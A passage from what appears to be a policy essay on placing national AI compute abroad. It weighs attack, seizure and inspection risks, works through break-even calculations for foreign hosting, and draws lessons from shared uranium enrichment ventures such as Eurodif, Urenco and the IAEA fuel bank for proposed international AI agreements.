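Some of the losses were permanent. Amazon divides its data centres in each region into separate zones so that one failure does not bring them all down. EnterpriseAM reports that the strikes damaged two zones in the Emirates, and that in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of them. Unlike Estonia, those customers had not kept another copy elsewhere.

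Brookings sets out four dangers for a country that puts advanced AI data centres abroad:

- Spies, criminals or insiders could steal models or sabotage the machines.
- The host could use its laws to demand data or change how the site operates.
- The host could gain leverage over the guest, because moving the site would be expensive.
- Somebody could attack the building.

A good hosting agreement can reduce the second and third dangers but not the fourth, because the attacker has not signed it. Luxembourg promises to protect Estonia's servers, and Saudi Arabia would promise to protect a private hub, but neither promise would stop an attack by Iran or Russia. A host can put the machines underground and buy air defences, though Brookings warns that these are costly and may not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can hit the power lines instead.

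The strikes also show that hosting foreign data centres can expose a country to attack by the guest's enemies. If Iran's stated reason was true, it attacked Bahrain's territory because of work an American company did there for the American government. A host might therefore ask to exclude military work from its data centres, which would also make them easier to open to inspectors.

Brookings asks which machines and which work can go to which countries, and under what conditions, and does not conclude that countries should keep all their compute at home. The strikes support this selective approach because they provide little evidence about hosting in general. A site in Iceland is much harder for Iran to reach than one in Bahrain, and an Emirati data centre run by an Emirati company could have been just as exposed as Amazon's.

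### How much risk a cheaper site can justify

Suppose a government can buy 10,000 chips at home or, because electricity and construction are cheaper, 15,000 abroad for the same money. It expects to use them for five years. The chips at home are safe, but at the start of each year the government may lose the ones abroad for good. The host might seize them, cut the power or be bombed. (A loss of chip supply could affect both sites, so the comparison leaves it out.)

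If *p* is the yearly risk of losing access and *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance of keeping it, the expected use over five years, in chip-years, is:

home = 5 × 10,000 = 50,000

abroad = 15,000 × (*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴ + *q*⁵)

The two are equal when *p* is about 13 per cent:

| Year | Chips at home | Expected chips abroad at 13% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 13,050 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 11,350 |
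| 3 | 10,000 | 9,880 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8,590 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 7,480 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,350 |

A 13 per cent yearly risk of losing the chips is surprisingly high to accept, since it gives the government only an even chance of still having them in the fifth year. The government breaks even because it gets so much more use out of them in the early years. The case for hosting abroad is stronger if chips lose value as they age. If each year of computing is worth 30 per cent less than the year before, the government can accept a yearly risk of about 17 per cent.

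But access is most likely to disappear in a crisis, when the government may need its chips most. Suppose that each year has a 20 per cent chance of a crisis, that computing is worth five times as much in a crisis year as in a normal one, and that the government can lose its foreign chips only when a crisis begins. An average year of computing is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times a normal year. The comparison becomes:

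home = 5 × 10,000 × 1.8 = 90,000

abroad = 15,000 × (1.8 − 5*p*) × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴)

The term 5*p* accounts for the chance *p* that access ends in a given year, when the lost computing would be worth five times the normal amount. The two sides are now equal at a yearly risk of about 7.9 per cent instead of 13.

| Value of computing in a crisis year | Highest yearly risk worth taking | Share of crises in which access could be lost |
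|---|---|---|
| Same as a normal year | 13% | 66% |
| 5 times a normal year | 7.9% | 40% |
| 10 times a normal year | 6.7% | 33% |

The last column is the easiest to apply to a real host. If computing is worth ten times as much in a crisis, the government should host it abroad only if it expects to keep access in at least two crises out of three. Estonia might reasonably trust Luxembourg that far, since both belong to the European Union and NATO. Qatar might also have trusted Saudi Arabia that far in 2016, but Saudi Arabia cut ties and closed their shared border the following year.

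These figures depend on the price advantage and on the assumption that the home site is perfectly safe. A site in Tallinn or Kyiv would not be, and the risk of its destruction would make the foreign site more attractive. The government could also split its budget, spending 80 per cent on 8,000 chips at home for hospitals and the armed forces and the rest on 3,000 chips abroad for work that can wait. Losing the foreign site would then cost a lot of money but would not endanger those essential services.

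### Letting inspectors in

Digital embassies show that some states will keep computers abroad if they retain sole control of them, but the host's promise not to enter could also keep inspectors out. Suppose Estonia replaced its backup servers in Luxembourg with 5,000 AI chips, and both countries had joined an agreement requiring each state to open every large cluster on its territory to inspectors. Luxembourg could not open this one because of its promise, and Estonia could argue that the cluster was not on its territory. Each government would then have an excuse for not declaring the chips.

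The 2017 agreement leaves another gap because it protects data storage devices from any restriction. Estonia could have a courier carry a trained model out of Luxembourg on a disk that Luxembourg's customs officers are not allowed to read.

The host could still measure the room's power use from outside. By Syed and colleagues' figures, 5,000 H100s in eight-chip servers would draw about 6.4 megawatts, far more than a backup of land registers would need. However, 16 H100s, the limit in MIRI's proposal, would draw only about 20 kilowatts and could pass for ordinary servers. The agreement also forbids Estonia to use the premises for anything incompatible with their purpose or with international law. Luxembourg could take a suspicious power reading to arbitration, though a training run might finish before the arbitrators met.

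Arms control agreements have covered weapons and facilities that one state keeps on another's territory. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Many of the American missiles were on bases in Western Europe, so the United States signed a separate agreement with Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands that allowed Soviet inspectors to visit those bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention more generally makes a state responsible for its own facilities on another state's territory and requires the host to help inspectors reach them.

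An AI agreement could divide duties between guest and host in the same way. The guest would declare its chips and waive inviolability in advance for the international agency's inspectors, but not for the host's police. The host would grant visas promptly, let inspectors read the electricity meter and keep a public list of the embassies on its territory. Saudi Arabia's draft already requires a register of hubs, which could also include the number of chips. Hosts would also have to turn away guests that refused inspection, because otherwise a state outside the agreement could put its chips in an inviolable building inside a member country.

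The agreement would need to say what happens if inspectors find a forbidden training run and the guest refuses to stop it. The host is the obvious enforcer because it controls the electricity, but a guest would hesitate to send its chips to a country that had an official reason to switch them off. The agreement could reduce that fear by letting the host cut power only after the agency had confirmed a violation, and by requiring it to restore power once the run had ended. A guest that intended to obey the limit would then face little extra risk.

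## The record of shared uranium enrichment

Governments have discussed sharing uranium enrichment plants since the 1950s, and a few have done it, but no rival states have yet put their AI chips in a common site. Enrichment is the closest precedent for shared compute because in both cases the same machines serve civilian and military purposes, and because governments that want their own plants, like those that want their own chips, usually say they don't trust foreigners to keep supplying them.

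### Fuel and bombs from one plant

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 3.5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 93 per cent. A modern enrichment plant raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas in a long series of centrifuges. The centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade goes into the early stages. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a country that starts from reactor fuel has less than half the work left to do. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). A plant that fuels one large reactor performs roughly 100,000 SWU a year, and enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. The plant could therefore make enough for about 20 bombs a year, or more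 than 40 if it started from reactor fuel.

On the usual reading, the Non-Proliferation Treaty nevertheless allows national enrichment. Its Article IV recognises the "inalienable right of all Parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy", as long as the purpose is peaceful and the state keeps its promises about weapons. The article doesn't mention enrichment, and the United States has long argued that it gives no specific right to enrich. The IAEA experts took the broader view that any state honouring the treaty may choose its own fuel cycle.

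### Iran's ten per cent of Eurodif

France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build one enrichment plant in southern France. Each partner would pay for a share of the plant and receive the same share of its output, but only France would hold the technology. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and Iran took over its 10 per cent share through a joint company with France. The shah also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

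Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. It set out its complaints in a diplomatic note reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). Iran found it astonishing that it had received no enriched uranium for its research reactor or its Bushehr power station, even though it owned 10 per cent of Eurodif and had lent the company $1 billion at a crucial moment. It also complained that Germany had stopped making Bushehr's fuel when 70 per cent was nearly ready, and that the United States had kept more than $2 million paid for research reactor fuel.

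The note leaves out Iran's part in the dispute. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the Eurodif agreement and stopped its payments because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back, and France demanded compensation for the cancelled orders. They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion in total. American prices had almost tripled since 1974, so this was worth about 60 per cent of what Iran had lent.

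By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again, and it asked for uranium under the old contract. France refused to deliver, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was already under Western sanctions at the time. The missing deliveries of the 1980s are poor evidence that foreign suppliers are unreliable, since Iran had cancelled first. The 1991 refusal is better evidence, because Iran was still an indirect shareholder and wanted to buy.

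Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it a claim to money but no way to get uranium out of the plant. French law alone governed the company. The partners could not see the technology, and Arms Control Today points out that this made it hard for them to judge the company's investments.

Co-ownership also hurt a partner that had no political quarrel with France. Italy had taken 23 per cent of Eurodif's output, but its nuclear programme slowed, and it had to pay for uranium it could not use. A government that commits to years of computing time at a shared AI site also risks paying for capacity it cannot use.

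### Urenco's plants at home

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and set up a joint company, Urenco, which now has plants in all three countries. A committee of the three governments oversees the company, and all three must agree before Urenco sells enrichment to other countries. The governments' main motive was commercial, since each could have developed centrifuges for its own reactors, but not at a competitive cost.

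Germany was the only partner that had to accept a foreign location. A German enrichment plant would have been politically sensitive in the early 1970s, so the first German-owned machines went into a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international staff. A plant at Gronau, in Germany, followed in 1985.

Even these three friendly governments struggled to share equally. They had planned to develop one type of centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They had also planned to each pay a third of the cost of every plant, but by the mid-1970s the host country was paying two-thirds, and its share later rose to 90 per cent. They brought all the plants back under single ownership only after that.

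Sharing the technology also helped it spread. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch supplier to Urenco in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He later passed them to Iran and Libya. Iran thus obtained Urenco's designs without ever joining it, although it had received no uranium from the consortium it had invested in. A joint AI project would face a worse version of this danger, because an employee could copy a finished model rather than designs that still had to be built.

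Urenco now guards its designs more closely. It owns a plant in the United States where Americans have no access to the centrifuge technology. France replaced the Eurodif plant with one that uses Urenco centrifuges, under an agreement among four governments to protect the design. The United States and France, both nuclear-armed, have thus accepted machines on their soil that they may not copy. Most countries with sovereign compute are in a similar position, because they own or rent American chips that they cannot make.

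### Why states refused to give up national plants

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, suggested allowing weapon-usable material in civilian programmes only under multilateral control. He then asked a group of experts to study the options. Their report, published in February 2005, considered guaranteeing fuel supplies to countries without plants, converting national plants into international ones, and building new joint plants.

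The IAEA experts thought states should take part voluntarily. A binding rule against national enrichment would change the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm. The experts thought such a rule might become possible if it applied to every state, including the nuclear powers, and if those powers took further steps to disarm. They blamed the failure of earlier schemes on weak economic incentives, national pride, worries about supply, and governments that had not taken the spread of nuclear weapons seriously enough.

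Argentina, which had its own enrichment plant, argued against compulsory sharing in *Multilateral nuclear fuel cycle arrangements* (2005), a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. It said that compulsory sharing would limit states' sovereignty, leave the profits with a few countries and restrict governments that had obeyed every rule. It added that no technology is bad in itself, and that slow disarmament discouraged other states from accepting new limits.

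Argentina also doubted that Urenco and Eurodif were good models. Most of their members belonged to the same economic and political union and had similar security policies, and both included a nuclear-armed state. The same objection applies to the European Union's joint purchase of gigafactory time. It shows that states which already share courts can share compute, but it is little evidence of whether the United States and China could.

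Cost cannot explain Argentina's position. The American Interest's *Containing the Nuclear Red Zone Threat* (2006) estimates that a national enrichment plant makes economic sense only for a country with at least ten large reactors, and Argentina had two smaller ones. Governments that will pay extra to enrich their own uranium may well pay extra for independence in chips.

Argentina preferred stronger inspections and had some experience with them. Argentina and Brazil had both developed enrichment under military governments that distrusted each other. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Neither had to close its plant or move it abroad. This is a more encouraging precedent for compute than Eurodif, but the two countries had stopped competing for a bomb before inspections began, whereas the United States and China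 are still competing over AI.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Since 2003, most proposals have offered countries a guaranteed supply of fuel instead of asking them to give up enrichment, as the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010) notes. The IAEA's fuel bank is the best-known result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and the investor Warren Buffett provided the first $50 million, governments added about $100 million, and Kazakhstan agreed in 2015 to host the bank. The uranium arrived in late 2019.

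The bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for around three years. The IAEA owns it. A member state may buy from it if a political dispute has cut off its fuel and it cannot find another supplier. The buyer does not have to renounce enrichment, but it must have all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, with no unresolved questions about compliance, and must pay the market price in advance.

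No state is known to have drawn on the bank. It can still be valuable as insurance, but its promise of supply is untested. Its conditions also exclude some of the countries most likely to need it. India does not qualify because its safeguards agreement covers only the sites it chose to list. Iran does not qualify because the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025.

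The fuel guarantee was fairly easy to offer because the world had spare enrichment capacity. In 2004 enrichment plants could perform 50 million separative work units (SWU) a year, while customers needed 38 million. Advanced chips, by contrast, are sold out, so a guaranteed delivery to Portugal would mean taking chips from another buyer, and Nvidia's largest customers would probably object.

### The Iranian talks of 2025 and 2026

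Twenty years ago Russia offered Iran a share in a joint enrichment company in Russia, and Iran gave no clear answer. On 31 May 2025 American negotiators reportedly proposed a regional consortium, according to The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*. Iran insisted that a consortium must not replace enrichment at home.

The Washington Institute describes three possible designs. Iran could pay for a share of a foreign plant and receive fuel, as it was supposed to from Eurodif. The members could divide the stages of production, with Iran, for example, converting uranium into gas and another country enriching it. Or Iran could host a plant that foreigners ran, but have no access to the technology. Iranian commentators have often suggested turning an existing site, Natanz or Fordow, into an internationally operated plant.

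The Institute argues that foreign ownership would not make a plant in Iran safe, because the government could seize it. Even American inspectors might not help, since Iran could take them hostage. The same worry leads Plan A to put each rival's data centres within the other's reach. It also explains why the two sides could not compromise, since Iran would not rely on a plant abroad and the United States would not rely on foreign ownership of one in Iran.

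War interrupted the talks before anyone could work out a compromise. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites on 22 June. Another war began on 28 February 2026. Judging by reports of negotiations that autumn, the parties seem to have stopped discussing a shared plant. In September, Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reported that Iran had offered to dilute its most enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. Under a later draft, which Business Today's *Iran may transfer enriched uranium to third country* describes as preliminary, Iran would either transfer or dilute the stockpile, with independent checks before each phase and possibly China as a guarantor.

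On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed Saudi report that the Trump administration would accept enrichment on Iranian soil to 3.67 per cent, the level allowed by the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA inspectors would return, and Iran would recover $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen funds. In April, the White House had called Iranian enrichment a "red line". If the report is right, Washington found it easier to accept a limited national plant than to persuade Iran to use a foreign one.

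### An IAEA for AI and a treaty on chips

Proposals to govern AI draw much more on nuclear inspections and export controls than on Eurodif. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to set safety standards, check that states comply, and spread the benefits of the technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would control chip exports much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls exports of nuclear material, which its members may export only under IAEA safeguards.

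A country could import large quantities of the most advanced chips if it regulated AI to the agency's standards and kept track of its chips. Its companies would have to tell the government about large data centres and about training runs above a threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ operations. They would also have to protect their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. Later, the government might have to approve a run before it starts. A country that failed to meet the standards could not import such chips until it did.

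Belfield would build this up in stages. Chipmakers and the biggest buyers would first record sales in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check at random whether chips were at their registered locations. New chips might later have to carry features that confirm their location or stop them from working unless permission is regularly renewed. Suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last stage.

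National programmes would lose little under this plan, because they could keep their chips at home and the agency's inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. The threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training, so India's EKA-1 model would fall far below it. Governments would probably object most to the remote permission, as they would to Plan A's "continue" messages.

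Belfield expects the agreement to work because so few companies make what AI needs. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three companies. These chipmaking companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those five could enforce the agreement by themselves.

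Belfield also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and efforts to make chips elsewhere, and that countries left without chips might resent it as another unfair division between those who may have a technology and those who may not. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. The nuclear comparison is weakest on this point, because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Without China, a chip agreement would be closer to an export-control club, although Belfield argues that it would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify.

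### Where chips differ from uranium

Belfield likens a training run to enrichment, since both turn a scarce input into something powerful at a large and visible site. But a country with a centrifuge plant and its own uranium can make fuel for decades without foreign help and learn to build more centrifuges, as Iran did, while having a data centre does not enable a country to make more chips. For a country that wants to stop relying on foreign suppliers, the equivalent of an enrichment plant is a chip factory, and almost no national programme includes a leading one.

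Chips also wear out and fall behind newer models within a few years. This gives suppliers more power to insist on inspections, because customers have to keep buying replacements, but it also makes supply harder to guarantee. Reactor fuel keeps well, and Arms Control Today's *National Fuel Stockpiles* considers whether countries could store it instead of building their own plants. Stored chips would soon be out of date, so a "chip bank" would have to hold something else, such as rights to future deliveries or computing time at several sites.

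Withholding new chips would also be too slow to stop a government that suddenly broke the agreement. A European gigafactory of the minimum size could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, and its government might not need the next shipment of chips for a year.

Compute is easier to share than enriched uranium because it can be used remotely. Iran needed uranium shipped from France, whereas a Latvian ministry can start using a Finnish cluster the same day. But the host can end that access just as quickly, while a newly refuelled reactor can usually run for at least a year. Break-even estimates for hosting chips abroad therefore depend heavily on whether access would continue through a crisis.

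The same cables make controls easier to evade. A country that cannot buy chips may rent them elsewhere, and someone can copy a model out of the shared site where it was trained without anybody noticing. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment, and tell from a few particles on a cloth what a plant has been making. They would have no equivalent way to count the copies of a model.

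Compute also has much broader civilian uses than enriched uranium, which mostly fuels reactors. Fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so a country can buy it abroad without giving up much. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and armed forces all want AI chips. This wide demand makes governments less willing to move their compute abroad and gives them more private owners to compensate if they do. The range of uses makes inspection slightly easier, because an agreement can exempt most of them and concentrate on the few sites big enough for dangerous training runs.

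### Supply, ownership and location

A supply guarantee has to hold during disputes between governments, since ordinary contracts usually work the rest of the time. A guarantee for compute would need to list the reasons a supplier may stop deliveries and let someone other than the supplier decide whether one applies. For the fuel bank, the IAEA makes that decision. At least two suppliers in different countries should also back the guarantee, or a single export ban could end it.

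Co-ownership protects a state only if it comes with practical control. Iran had a larger stake in Eurodif than many countries could expect in a shared AI site, but it could neither run the plant nor collect the uranium enriched there. Each Urenco partner had access to the technology, a veto over foreign sales and eventually a plant at home. The size of its stake should therefore matter less to a minority partner in a shared AI site than whether its own staff work there, whether it can run jobs without asking the host, and whether it may keep a copy of any model it helps to train. Letting partners keep copies would worry anyone who wanted the site to limit the spread of dangerous AI, much as Khan's theft worried Urenco.

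No member of Eurodif or Urenco closed a working commercial plant at home in exchange for a share of one abroad. Germany agreed to enrich uranium in the Netherlands before it had a plant of its own, and it later built one at home.
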